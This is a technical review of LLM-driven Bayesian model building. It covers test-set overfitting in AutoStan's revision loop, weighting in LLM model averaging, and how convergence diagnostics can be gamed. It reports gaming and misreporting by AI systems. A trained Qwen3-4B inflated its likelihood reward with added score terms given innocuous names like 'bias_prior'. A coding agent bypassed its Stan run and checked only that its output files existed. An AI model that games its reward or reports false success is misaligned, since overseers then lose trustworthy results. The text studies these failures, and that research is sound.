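An automated builder could apply this correction with almost no extra work if it logs the scores of the models it rejects as well as those it keeps. But the formula treats the candidates as separate draws from one distribution, which poorly describes a chain of revisions.

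### Why revising is worse than choosing from a list

A builder might propose twenty changes to a model, none of which affects how well it really predicts. Each change shifts the measured score by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the builder tests each change separately against the original model and keeps the one that scores highest, the expected gain in measured score is 1.87s.

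Suppose the builder instead keeps any change that raises the score and makes the next change on top of it. Half of the proposals are discarded and add nothing, while the other half permanently add their lucky error to the score. Each proposal adds 0.40s on average, so twenty add 8.0s. This is more than four times the illusory gain from testing twenty changes without building on earlier ones. In practice the gain grows more slowly, because real changes overlap and partly fit the same noise.

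McLatchie and Vehtari observed such compounding in forward search, where the analyst adds one predictor at a time, picking the one that most improves the leave-one-out score. They simulated data with 100 predictors, 15 of which mattered. With few observations, the search reached models that beat a well-regularised model with all the predictors on leave-one-out score, but not on independent test data. The bias became negligible once there were more than about four observations per predictor. With only one observation per predictor, even McLatchie and Vehtari's corrected scores remained slightly optimistic.

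A more general limit comes from counting how much the builder learns about the test data. Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as whether a prediction was wrong, averaged over n test cases. For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that this average misses the true value by more than t:

Pr(error > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.043 for 1,000 test cases.

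Next, suppose the builder receives b bits of feedback from the test set, for instance b answers to the question "did the score improve?". Hold the training data and the builder's random choices fixed. The test set can then influence the builder only through those bits, so it can end with at most 2^b different models. Adding up the chances of a large error over all of them gives

t = √((b · ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n)

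This way of counting possible outputs is the description-length argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), which also proves that the argument holds when each analysis depends on earlier results. The table gives the 95 percent margins for 1,000 test cases.

| Feedback to the builder | Bits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.043 |
| Which of 21 models written in advance did best | 4.4 | 0.058 |
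| Better or worse, after each of 20 revisions | 20 | 0.094 |
| A score with 10,000 possible values, after each of 20 revisions | 266 | 0.307 |

In the second and third rows, the builder tests 21 models. But in the third row, different answers would have led to different revisions, so the bound has to cover about a million models the builder might have ended with. Printing the score to four decimal places, as in the last row, makes the guarantee almost useless.

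These margins are upper bounds, and a builder that ignores the last digits of the score will overfit less than the number of bits allows. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a related result that replaces the number of bits with the mutual information between the dataset and the output, which measures how much the output depends on the data. The bound also requires a loss with a fixed range. NLPD has no upper limit, because one observation to which the model assigned almost no probability density can raise it by any amount, so the guarantee applies only if the loss is capped.

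### AutoStan's search

AutoStan, which Dürr published in March 2026, is the kind of loop these arguments describe. It runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the model Sonnet 4.6. The agent receives a file of about 56 lines that contains general advice on Bayesian modelling and specifies NLPD on the test set as the only metric.

The agent reads a short description of the dataset and explores the training data. It writes a simple Stan program and runs a scoring script, which fits the program and prints the test NLPD with the sampler's diagnostics. Then it proposes a change, runs the script again and decides whether to keep the change or revert it. It stops after three proposals in a row without improvement, or after twenty models in total. File permissions prevent it from reading the test data, but it sees the test score after every attempt.

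Dürr counts five datasets but reports results for six runs. For the simulated data, the oracle is the true data-generating process, scored on the same test data.

| Run | Training / test cases | First NLPD | Best NLPD | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, small | 160 / 40 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.494 |
| Groups, large | 800 / 200 | 1.404 | 1.401 | 1.404 |
| Varying slopes | 300 / 75 | 1.818 | 1.274 | 1.263 |
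| Curve with outliers, small | 68 / 30 | 2.248 | 1.124 | 0.944 |
| Curve with outliers, large | 500 / 200 | 2.159 | 1.226 | 1.144 |
| German football results | 207 / 99 | 1.566 | 1.543 | none |

Most of the improvement is real. On the larger curve dataset, the agent began with a straight line and normal errors. Its first revision, a cubic curve with a heavy-tailed error distribution, lowered the NLPD by 0.84 per test point, or 168 over all 200 points. Later it switched to a sine wave and recovered a frequency close to the true 1.2, then modelled the outliers as a separate component. It couldn't have matched the oracle's score, because the oracle was given the information that the test set contained no outliers. On the small grouped dataset, the agent wrote the correct model on its first attempt, and three further ideas all made the score worse.

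The results were different for the large grouped dataset, whose true process gives each of twenty groups its own mean and all observations the same normal noise. The agent's first model had that structure and scored 1.4036. The agent then accepted four changes in a row.

| Change | Gain in NLPD |
|---|---|
| Non-centred parameterisation of the group means | 0.0001 |
| A separate spread for each group | 0.0010 |
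| Heavy-tailed errors | 0.0007 |
| Tighter priors based on the data | 0.0004 |

A non-centred parameterisation draws each group mean as a standard normal variable and then rescales it. This can help the sampler, but the model is still the same, so its predictions should not change. The gain of 0.0001 is almost certainly simulation noise. The next two changes added features that the true process doesn't have.

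The agent also tested whether the heavy tails were useful by going back to normal errors, and the score got worse by 0.0020. This ablation used the same 200 test points that had favoured heavy tails in the first place. Dürr calls it a principled ablation that confirmed the benefit, but the errors were not actually heavy-tailed.

In the run with varying slopes, the largest gain, 0.51, came from correctly giving each group its own line. After the agent also let intercepts and slopes correlate, the score was 1.3073. The agent then accepted heavy tails, a separate spread for each group, curvature, further correlations and finally a bend in every line at x = 0, although the true lines are straight. These additions closed about three quarters of the remaining gap to the oracle, so a model that scores closer to the oracle does not necessarily have a structure closer to the truth.

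### Which of these gains could be noise?

Each test point contributes to both models' scores, so the relevant quantity is the difference at each point:

dᵢ = log p_new(yᵢ) − log p_old(yᵢ)

The average of the dᵢ is the gain in NLPD, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n. Comparing the two models' separate standard errors would greatly overstate the uncertainty in the gain. On the large grouped dataset, even the true model's NLPD has a standard error of about 0.05, but much of that error is common to all reasonable models and cancels in the difference.

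Dürr doesn't report standard errors for the differences, but a rough calculation gives their scale. If two normal models differ by 2 percent in their fitted standard deviation, the differences dᵢ have a standard deviation of about 0.028, and over 200 points the standard error of the gain is 0.0020. The four accepted changes gained 0.0022 altogether. The first and last models in that run probably differ by more than 2 percent at many points, so the real standard error is likely larger.

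Even this comparison is too generous, because it ignores that the agent tried seven changes in that run. By the earlier arithmetic, seven useless changes would gain 2.8s on average, so score movements with a standard deviation s of only 0.0008 would account for the whole improvement. In total elpd the gain is 0.44, and the bend in the lines added about 0.76, both far below McLatchie and Vehtari's threshold of 4. A loop that required a lead of 4 would have rejected both changes but kept the first big revisions of the curve.

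Dürr acknowledges that iterating against a fixed test set risks mild overfitting, that beating the oracle isn't statistically meaningful, and that the bend is an artefact of the search. He suggests cross-validation or changing the test set periodically, which would require more computation. Cross-validation would reduce the noise by using more of the data, but a builder that receives the score after every revision can still adapt to it.

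He also argues that a person can read the finished Stan program and judge whether an improvement reflects real insight. That works when the features have a known meaning, but the columns in the varying-slopes run had anonymous names, and a reader couldn't have told from the code that the lines should be straight.

Dürr recommends NLPD because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the true predictive distribution has the best score on average over all possible data. But on 200 particular points, some wrong distribution nearly always scores better than the true one, and a long enough search can find it.

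The loss in predictive accuracy is probably small in all six runs. The damage to the model's structure is greater, and Dürr presents that structure as AutoStan's advantage over black-box predictors. In the football run, the agent accepted a separate home advantage for each team for a gain of 0.003 over 99 matches. Dürr then reports which clubs benefit most from playing at home. Those estimates may be right, but the gain in score is little reason to include them, and with real data there is no oracle to check against.

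### Does averaging the models avoid the problem?

Since the bias comes from picking a winner, a natural reply is not to pick one. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, has a language model write many Stan programs from a description of the problem and then averages their answers. For a quantity of interest z, data x and models m₁ to m_N, the result is

p(z | x) ≈ Σₙ wₙ · p(z | x, mₙ), where wₙ ∝ p(x | mₙ)

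Each model's weight in the average is proportional to its marginal likelihood, p(x | mₙ). The language model receives the description and the variable types but not the observed values, and it never revises its proposals. Scores therefore cannot influence the candidates, which removes the adaptive part of the problem. If one of the candidates were true and the language model's proposals were a sensible prior, the average would also reflect the right amount of uncertainty about which candidate was true.

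In Domke's experiments, the language model wrote 1,024 programs for most problems, and the weighted average of the models often came close to choosing just one. Many models contributed when the task was to estimate a coin's bias from 20 flips. In a problem about opinion polls, one model got essentially all the weight, and the result had no obvious advantage over an unweighted average. In a third problem, the user had recorded rain for 22 days and wanted a forecast for the next day. The unweighted average gave a 57 percent chance of rain, while the weighted average gave 79 percent and relied mainly on one model.

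The weights collapse because marginal likelihoods multiply across observations. An average advantage of 0.05 in log density per observation becomes odds of about 22,000 to 1 after 200 observations. Those odds would be appropriate if one of the two models were true, but when both are wrong, they amount to near-certainty that a false model is true.

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replace Domke's weighting with stacking, which picks the mixture of models with the best leave-one-out score. They predicted losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires in American counties, using 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. Under Domke's weighting, the top model's weights for the three hazards were 1.000, 1.000 and 0.998. Stacking shared the weight between two or three models and predicted about as well as Domke's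 weighting.

Stacking can split weight between models that make nearly the same predictions. This seems to have happened for floods, where stacking moved 41 percent of the weight to a second model but the test score stayed at −370.340 to three decimal places. Stacking also fits its weights to noisy leave-one-out scores, here from 20 counties, so the weights can reintroduce some selection-induced bias.

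*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSMC, which keeps a population of candidate simulators and weights each by an estimate of its marginal likelihood. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, ModelSMC resamples the population in proportion to the weights. It then copies some candidates unchanged and has a language model rewrite the others using feedback on their ancestors.

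The population of candidate models can reveal more than the single best one. In ten runs of ModelSMC on the same ten recordings from real neurons, nine favoured adding the same kind of slow potassium current, while several choices of a second current remained plausible. This agreement is evidence that the search is stable, but it can't rule out a fluke in the shared data.

Wahl and colleagues prove that the weighted population converges to the correct distribution over models, but only for an idealised version with exact likelihoods and proposals that match the prior. The practical version estimates the likelihoods and shows the language model how earlier candidates performed. It can also count the same data more than once, because a copy that survives resampling is weighted by its full likelihood again in the next round. A model favoured 3 to 1 can become favoured 9 to 1 this way, without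 new observations.

The main results table in that paper still reports the score of each run's best candidate on the data used to select it. A version of the method that keeps only one candidate had better median scores on all three tasks, though Wahl and colleagues describe the performance as comparable.

The weights can be wrong for a reason unrelated to sampling noise. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, compares centred and non-centred versions of the same hierarchical model, the same rewriting that AutoStan accepted for a difference of 0.0001. The two versions have identical marginal likelihoods, but Domke's procedure uses a lower bound that is looser for one version than for the other. With eight groups, the model got 1.9 times as much weight in one form as in the other, and with 64 groups it got 8.9 times as much.

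Under a simpler approximation, the favoured form changed with the model and the data, so no single way of writing programs would fix the problem. Across six language models, the share of programs written in centred form ranged from none to all. Xu proposes generating equivalent versions of each program, checking that they match and keeping the tightest bound.

All of these weights depend only on how the candidate models perform relative to each other. If all the candidates leave out an important variable, as the Poisson and negative binomial models did in the example with two groups of patients, any average of them leaves it out too.

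## Can convergence diagnostics pass while the inference stays wrong?

Convergence diagnostics can pass while the inference stays wrong because they compare the sampler's draws with one another, not with the data or the true posterior. All the chains may miss the same part of the posterior, or they may correctly find the posterior of a model that describes the data badly. An automated builder can also rerun the sampler or edit the model until the diagnostics pass, and some of these changes hide the problem instead of fixing it.

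### What the three diagnostics measure

A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler starts each chain at some set of parameter values, then repeatedly proposes a move and accepts or rejects it by a rule that leads the chain toward the posterior. The early draws depend on the starting point, so the software discards them as warm-up, or burn-in. Stan and PyMC usually use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current position as a ball rolling over a landscape and follows its path in short numerical steps. The sampler is guaranteed to give the right answer only after infinitely many draws, so a finite run can be far off.

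Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give the usual formula for R-hat. For chains of N draws each, it is

R-hat = √[ ((N − 1)/N · W + B/N) / W ]

Here W is the average variance within the chains and B/N is the variance of the chains' means. Software first splits each chain in half, so that a drifting chain yields two halves with different means. If four chains each have a standard deviation of 1, and three settle around 0 while the fourth settles around 4, R-hat is about 2.1. If all four settle around 0, it is about 1.00. The usual cutoff was once 1.1, but R-hat can fall below that well before the chains converge, so Vehtari and colleagues recommend 1.01.

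Successive draws resemble each other, and the effective sample size corrects for this. It divides the number of draws by the autocorrelation time, which is roughly the number of draws needed to produce one independent value. With an autocorrelation time of 20, 4,000 draws are equivalent to 200 independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an effective sample size of more than 400, which puts the simulation error of a posterior mean at about 5 percent of the posterior standard deviation. They also recommend calculating a separate effective sample size for the tails, because chains often explore the centre of a distribution better than its extremes.

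Divergences usually occur where the posterior curves too sharply for the step size, so they can reveal a region the sampler has trouble entering. But if no chain comes near a region, the divergences, effective sample size and R-hat can't reveal it.

### The computation can be right when the model is wrong

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often convergence diagnostics catch modelling mistakes. They built 200 test cases from 14 kinds of mistake, such as using a normal likelihood for data with outliers. Every faulty program ran without an error.

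| Check used alone | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out score | 59% | 0% |
| All three together | 88% | 2% |

The held-out check had an advantage because it compared each program's score with that of a known correct program. Even allowing for that, the sampler diagnostics did very badly. Most of what they caught was one design that made up 5 percent of the cases, a hierarchical model written in a form that samplers handle poorly, with an R-hat of 1.15 and 104 divergences. That program defines the same distribution as the correct version, so its fault was in the computation, not the model. The diagnostics passed nearly everything else.

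A builder could introduce two of the other faults while trying to make a sampler converge. One regression program fixed the noise at 0.05 instead of estimating it, and another gave the slope a prior centred on −20 with a standard deviation of only 0.3. Both faults showed up in the held-out score.

Xu and colleagues also found the opposite error in mixture models, where the sampler often failed to explore the posterior even when the program was correct. They therefore left mixtures out of their main results. A builder that must pass R-hat will likewise tend to replace mixtures with models that are easier to sample, even when the data come from a mixture.

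### Rerunning the sampler until the chains agree

The mildest way to pass a convergence diagnostic is to keep the sampler running and stop as soon as the diagnostic looks good. *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics* (Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal, 1997) shows that this distorts the result even with a perfect sampler, one that produces independent draws from the posterior. In its example, the user averages the draws in batches, stops when two successive averages nearly coincide, and reports the average of the last batch. If f is the density of a batch average, the chance that two independent averages both land near x is proportional to f(x)². The reported average therefore follows the squared density, which is more concentrated around its peak than f.

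For normal draws, this halves the variance of the reported average without changing its expected value. For skewed draws, the expected value shifts too, for example from 1 to 0.95 with batches of ten from an exponential distribution of mean 1.

Cowles and colleagues then tested a commonly used diagnostic. They started 300 chains in the correct distribution, so no warm-up was necessary. When a chain failed the diagnostic, they discarded early draws until it passed. This affected 41 to 49 chains, depending on the version of the diagnostic. In those chains, the mean squared error for one parameter was 33 to 125 percent higher than for the full runs. With a slow-moving sampler, it was two to four times as high, and the intervals were up to 3.5 percent too narrow. Part of the increase may be because the chains that failed were unusual to begin with.

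Running a sampler longer is a legitimate fix when there are too few draws or the warm-up is too short. Cowles and colleagues recommend using pilot chains to choose the warm-up, then basing the estimates on a fresh run with that warm-up fixed in advance.

Rerunning with new random seeds can do much more damage. Suppose the posterior has two well-separated modes, and each of four chains settles in the larger one with probability 0.8. All four end up in the same mode with probability

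0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.41

so a single run gives a false pass 41 percent of the time and a correct warning 59 percent of the time. An agent that may try five times and stops at the first pass will get one with probability 1 − 0.59⁵, or 93 percent. Its final run will have an R-hat near 1 and a large effective sample size, and will describe only one mode.

The agent can fix this with almost no extra work by keeping the chains from all five runs and computing R-hat across all twenty, which will all agree only about 1 percent of the time. A rerun is a fair repair if the first run crashed or a chain started at impossible values, provided the log records both runs. The agent can't treat the 80 percent as the probability of the larger mode, because where a chain settles also depends on where it started.

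A single run can pass falsely if every chain starts in the same place. For example, if all four chains start at the best fit found by an optimiser, they may all stay in that mode. Vehtari and colleagues advise starting the chains at diverse points because R-hat is meant to test whether the result still depends on where the chains started.

Starting every chain at the same point sometimes solves a real problem, though. In *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026), some chains began far in the tail of the prior. The sampler's default steps were large enough to bring them back, but 11 to 22 percent of transitions diverged. Starting the chains at the prior median and using smaller steps cut this to between 0.5 and 4.2 percent. According to the paper, the original divergences had not biased the answer. The repair was legitimate because it addressed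 a known cause without changing the model, although chains that share a start are less likely to reveal a second mode.

### Making the posterior easier to sample

A tighter prior can remove a region that is difficult to sample, as in a hierarchical model of the eight-schools data. These data, one of the benchmarks in *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025), record the estimated effects of coaching on test scores in eight schools. The standard model gives each school its own true effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. As τ shrinks toward 0, all eight effects must lie close to μ, and the posterior narrows like the neck of a funnel. A step size that suits the wide part is too large for the neck, so the sampler diverges there or fails to enter.

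An agent can stop the divergences and pass the diagnostics with a prior that keeps τ above 10, but this also rules out the possibility that coaching works about equally well everywhere. The best estimate for every school is 7.7 points if τ is 0. For the first school, where the measured effect was 28, the estimate rises to 14.2 if τ is 10, which is nearly twice as high.

The proper repair here is the non-centred parameterisation, which makes the funnel easier to explore. A tighter prior would also be legitimate if, say, earlier coaching studies had found that effects clearly varied.

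Fixing a parameter at a constant removes both its uncertainty and its R-hat. This is reasonable when the value comes from outside the model, but not when it was chosen only because the chains converge with it. The eight-schools model, for example, reasonably treats each school's standard error as known.

Sampler settings are the safest thing to change because a longer run or smaller steps don't change the posterior. Smaller steps often remove divergences by following the curves more accurately, but the chains may then move so slowly that they still miss the neck. Some settings can also lower the number of divergences without fixing the problem. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, a program passes with up to 15 divergences. If 2 percent of transitions diverge, the program fails with 1,200 draws (about 24 divergences) but passes with 600 (about 12).

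### Was AutoStan's fixed outlier scale a repair?

AutoStan, the coding agent that revises Stan programs to improve a held-out score, once fixed a parameter in this way. It was modelling a curve with outliers as a mixture of two normal distributions around the same curve:

y ~ (1 − π) · Normal(μ(x), σ(x)) + π · Normal(μ(x), σ_out)

The first part covers ordinary points and the second covers the outliers, with π as the share of outliers. Dürr reports that the chains assigned the outliers to different parts, that R-hat reached 1.52, and that the agent solved this by fixing σ_out at 10 after inspecting the data. The order of events is slightly different in the log of attempts.

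| Attempt | Outlier scale | NLPD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Estimated | 1.2635 | Keep |
| 9 | Fixed at 10 | 1.2325 | Keep |
| 10 | Estimated, with a new prior | 1.3529 | Revert (R-hat 1.52) |
| 11 | Fixed at 10, more flexible σ(x) | 1.2256 | Keep |

The agent had already fixed the scale, and the high R-hat appeared when it tried to estimate the scale again.

The change probably corrected a real problem in predicting ordinary points. Dürr attributes the trouble to label switching, in which the two parts of a mixture trade roles. But pure label switching wouldn't affect the predictions, because the relabelled model is the same model, and here the NLPD rose by 0.120. The two parts also aren't fully interchangeable, since σ(x) varies along the curve and σ_out doesn't. More likely, some chains had settled in a worse fit, and fixing the scale kept them out of it.

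The number 10 has much weaker support. Dürr accepts priors based on the data when the goal is prediction, because the held-out test set remains "an honest judge". However, this test set contained no outliers, so doubling the scale to 20 would barely have changed the score. The true outliers were shifted by 10 to 15 units, whereas a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 puts 68 percent of them within 10 units of the curve. Anyone who used the model to study the outliers would get a wrong description of them, with no uncertainty about their scale. The agent could instead have estimated σ_out and required only that it be larger than σ(x), which would have kept the parts in their roles without choosing a number.

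### Rewriting programs until the diagnostics pass

Kanda and colleagues made diagnostics a formal condition for accepting a model. Their system, RefineStat, uses small open language models of up to 8 billion parameters to write PyMC programs. It blocks invalid code during generation, fits each complete program and applies seven checks:

- R-hat of at most 1.05
- effective sample size of at least 400 for the centre of the posterior
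- effective sample size of at least 100 for the tails
- no divergences
- an energy diagnostic that flags poor exploration
- reliable leave-one-out weights for at least 80 percent of the observations
- a finite leave-one-out score.

A program is acceptable if it passes five of the seven checks. If it passes fewer, the language model rewrites the likelihood up to twice, then the prior. The search ends after four acceptable programs or 100 attempts and returns the program with the best leave-one-out score.

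With RefineStat, about half of the small models' programs ran, compared with 11 percent for the same models without constraints. One model never produced a valid program alone but succeeded on all five datasets with RefineStat. The table gives that model's results and compares the leave-one-out elpd of its programs with that of an expert's programs (higher is better).

| Dataset | Checks passed, of 7 | RefineStat elpd | Expert elpd |
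|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | 5 | −30.7 | −30.7 |
| Dugongs | 7 | 8.4 | 22.4 |
| Peregrine falcons | 6.5 | −114.3 | −112.6 |
| Infant heart surgery | 7 | −46.5 | −39.7 |
| Simulated Poisson process | 6.5 | −23.4 | −26.5 |

The two programs with perfect diagnostics fell furthest behind the expert, while the eight-schools program matched the expert despite 102 divergences. Five datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a high diagnostic score didn't guarantee a good model. Kanda and colleagues call the dugong result slightly lower, though the gap is about half a unit of log density per animal. By a rough calculation, a straight line would score 8.4 on those data. A straight line is very easy to sample, but it can't capture the fact that dugongs stop growing as they age.

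With a different language model, the unconstrained program for the simulated Poisson process had an R-hat of 4.13. RefineStat brought this down to 1.00, which made the answer reliable, but the new program was a poor model. Its elpd was −152, far below the expert's −26.5. Kanda and colleagues are right that the original program's score of −21.6 can't be trusted when its chains disagree so badly.

Rewriting can also change what the model is about. Kanda and colleagues show three programs for the same dataset as examples of the structures their system can explore. The first predicts the variable C from the year, while the third uses C as an input to predict a different variable, N. In the second, the formula for the mean of C contains C itself, so the program could reproduce every observed value without describing how the population changes. No convergence diagnostic tests for this. Kanda and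 colleagues acknowledge that they left out predictive checks, which often require a person's judgement.

### Stronger diagnostics and their blind spots

Some false passes come from weaknesses in R-hat. The older formula compares means and variances, so it misses chains that have the same mean but different spreads, and it fails when the posterior has infinite variance. Vehtari and colleagues replace the draws with their ranks across all chains, convert the ranks to normal scores and then compute R-hat. They also compute it on the draws' distances from the median, which detects differences in spread. They simulated four chains, giving one a third of the others' variance or, when the target was a Cauchy distribution, shifting one. The older R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in both cases, while the new one detected the problem.

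The new version is better at detecting disagreement between chains, but the chains won't disagree if they are all in the same mode.

Simulation-based calibration compares the sampler with known answers:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that value.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data and count how many posterior draws fall below the true value.
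4. Repeat this many times. If the computation is correct, every possible count is equally likely.

Simulation-based calibration can expose errors that all the chains share, but it can miss a faulty program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true value and the draws then come from the same distribution, so the true value's rank among the draws is still uniformly distributed. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, point out that earlier versions of the method could never detect this fault. They fix this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, and find the joint likelihood especially useful.

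Even the improved method can't test whether the model suits the real data, because it only uses data simulated from the model. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, simulation-based calibration flagged 5 percent of both the faulty and the correct programs, so it did no better than chance. It also won't catch an overly tight prior. If the prior keeps τ above 10, no simulated dataset will come from the neck of the funnel, and the check will pass. The method also requires many refits, which Xu and colleagues could run only for small models.

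### Has anyone observed gaming?

No study appears to have shown an automated builder gaming convergence diagnostics, so this remains a prediction. The necessary moves all exist, and because each rerun gives another chance to pass, a builder rewarded for passing could almost certainly exploit reruns. Kanda and colleagues filtered programs by their diagnostics, but they didn't train a language model to pass them or look for gaming.

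AutoStan provides little evidence either way. Its agent rejected a model with 15 divergences and another with 282 divergences and an R-hat of 1.63, which Dürr takes as a sign that the agent knows when to stop. Both models had worse held-out scores than the current best, as did the mixture with an R-hat of 1.52. The held-out score was the agent's only metric, and rejecting these models did not worsen it.

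*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a related shortcut. A coding agent had to estimate two parameters of a hierarchical model by running Stan on 30 rows of data. It computed the values separately on a grid, saved them as its answer, and stopped the unfinished Stan run after about three minutes. Its last check confirmed only that the files existed and contained numbers. When a verifier reran the agent's script, the sampler produced values around 10¹⁹, and the submission failed two of six tests. The agent had not manipulated any diagnostic, and the verifier found the problem only because it repeated the computation.

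Researchers could test this directly by giving a builder a posterior with two known modes, rewarding it for a low R-hat, and recording every run, including the ones it discards.

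## What happens when the model's program computes its own score?

A program that computes its own score can raise that score without predicting any better. Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking, and they designed a restricted modelling language that prevents it. The language guarantees that the score comes from a real probability distribution, but that distribution can still describe the data badly.

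### A score that has to add up

The score in their main experiment is the log of the marginal likelihood. For a program with parameters θ and a dataset y, the marginal likelihood is

Z(y) = ∫ p(θ) · p(y | θ) dθ

A genuine probabilistic model divides a total probability of 1 among all the datasets that could have occurred. The total mass of a program,

M = Σ Z(y), summed over every possible y,

must therefore equal 1. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. Karwowski and colleagues count any program with a different total as likelihood hacking, whatever its author intended and whether or not the score goes up.

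Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, so M is easy to compute. If the chance of heads, θ, has a uniform prior, the model gives probability 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails and 1/12 to each of the six mixed sequences. These sum to 1. A normalised model of three binary outcomes can't give any sequence a probability above 1, so its log score can't be above 0.

If the program adds a constant of 3 to its log score, every Z(y) grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, and so does M. The score for the sequence heads, heads, tails rises from −2.48 to 0.52, which is impossible because a log probability can't exceed 0.

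Samplers can draw from a posterior without computing its normalizing constant, Z(y). Probabilistic languages therefore let users add any term to the log density, through `pm.Potential` in PyMC, `target +=` in Stan and similar features elsewhere. Statisticians use these features to write priors and likelihoods that the language doesn't supply. But added terms can also change Z(y), which makes it unreliable for comparing programs. Domke's averaging scheme weights programs by marginal likelihood, so adding a constant of 3 to a program's log density would multiply its weight by about 20.

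A short formula shows why this undermines the search for a better model. Let h be the true distribution of the data, and let q = Z/M be the program's distribution after rescaling it to a total of 1. The average log score is

E[log Z(y)] = E[log h(y)] − KL(h ‖ q) + log M

The first term depends only on the data. KL(h ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the truth and is 0 when they are equal. Karwowski and colleagues give the version with M = 1, where a higher average score always means a distribution closer to the truth. If M can vary, increasing it also raises the score, without limit, through the log M term.

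For three flips of a fair coin, the true model's average score is −2.08, and the average for a model with a uniform prior is −2.21. Better modelling could therefore raise the second model's average score by at most 0.13, while adding the constant raises it by 3.

### Other ways to change the total

The table applies several faults to the same coin-flip model and scores each version on heads, heads, tails.

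| Program | Log score | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine model | −2.48 | 1 |
| Adds a constant of 3 | 0.52 | 20.1 |
| Sums two copies of each flip's likelihood without halving | −0.41 | 8 |
| Sets each flip's chance of heads to the observed result | 0 | 8 |
| Never scores the flips | 0 | 8 |
| Scores every flip twice | −4.65 | 0.34 |

Only the constant produces a score above 0. The other faulty programs have scores that a normalised model could also get, so they can be detected only by checking the total.

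One program in the training runs computed its predictions from the observed results. It took the log odds of each result, divided them by the sum of two parameters, and converted the answer back to a probability. The log odds of a result that has already happened are infinite and stay infinite after the division, so in theory the program gives probability 1 to whatever occurred.

Scoring a coin flip twice lowers the score, because squaring a probability below 1 makes it smaller. But densities can exceed 1, so scoring the same data twice can raise the score when measurements are continuous and precise. Squaring a normal density with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a curve with a total mass of 2.8, compared with 0.28 for a standard deviation of 1. Whether this exploit raises the score can therefore depend on the units.

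### What turned up in training

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, to write PyMC programs for three binary outcomes. The reward was the log marginal likelihood, estimated by sequential Monte Carlo. This method moves a weighted population of parameter values from the prior to the posterior. They capped the reward at 20 to keep training stable.

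The language model was trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes many answers to the same prompt and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each step used 5 prompts, with 160 programs per prompt.

Every five steps, the researchers sampled 5 to 10 programs and estimated M for each by running it on all eight possible datasets. They flagged a program if log M was more than 0.05 away from 0. In both runs, one of the eight programs checked at step 5 was flagged.

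| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs using `pm.Potential` | 804 | 606 |
| Programs scoring above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the cap of 20 | 5 | 12 |

The outliers scored between 7 and 20. A score of 7 means the program gave one dataset a "probability" of about 1,100. Every program that scored above 3 contained an added score term, sometimes with another exploit.

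Even so, exploits stayed rare, with about 1 in 330 valid programs scoring above 0. The periodic checks used very small samples, and their failure rates were much higher, peaking at 12.5 percent in one run and 20 percent in the other. The 12.5 percent peak was one failure in eight, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 53 percent.

GRPO could make a rare exploit spread because a program's influence on the update grows with the distance between its score and the group average. If 159 programs score −2 and one scores 20, the outlier is 159 times as far from the average as each of the others. Runs of fewer than 30 steps are too short to show whether exploits would eventually dominate.

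For comparison, the researchers had seven untrained language models write 1,400 programs, and a simple classifier flagged 0.79 percent of them as containing some exploit. In the training runs, `pm.Potential` appeared in 4.6 and 3.6 percent of valid programs. The increase is only a rough guide to the effect of training, because Qwen3-4B wasn't among the seven models and the percentages measure different things.

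Some exploits probably didn't need training. One program from step 0 scored 7.62, partly because of an added term. If step 0 is the batch written before the first update, as the numbering suggests, the untrained model wrote that program. A builder that writes many programs and keeps the one with the best score could therefore run into the same problem without training, though not every exploit raises the score.

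### Exploits that look like ordinary modelling

Several of the added terms had reassuring names such as "regularisation". One, called "bias_prior", added −10 · log(p + 0.000001) to the log score, where p is the chance of a 1. This adds about 7 if p is 0.5 and about 69 if p is 0.001. Unlike a constant, it also changes the posterior, pulling p toward 0 regardless of the data, so the model gets worse as its score improves.

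Karwowski and colleagues describe such names as camouflage. That fairly describes the effect, but it doesn't show that the language model was hiding anything. People write regularisers with `pm.Potential`, and a model trained on their code would tend to pick similar names.

In a second task, a regression with three predictors, the program added log(σ) − 1 to the score, where σ is the spread of the residuals, with a comment that this would make the model easier to identify. The program's prior for σ was a half-Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean, so the added term makes the total mass infinite. The line looks even more ordinary than the previous example, and a statistician might write it in good faith.

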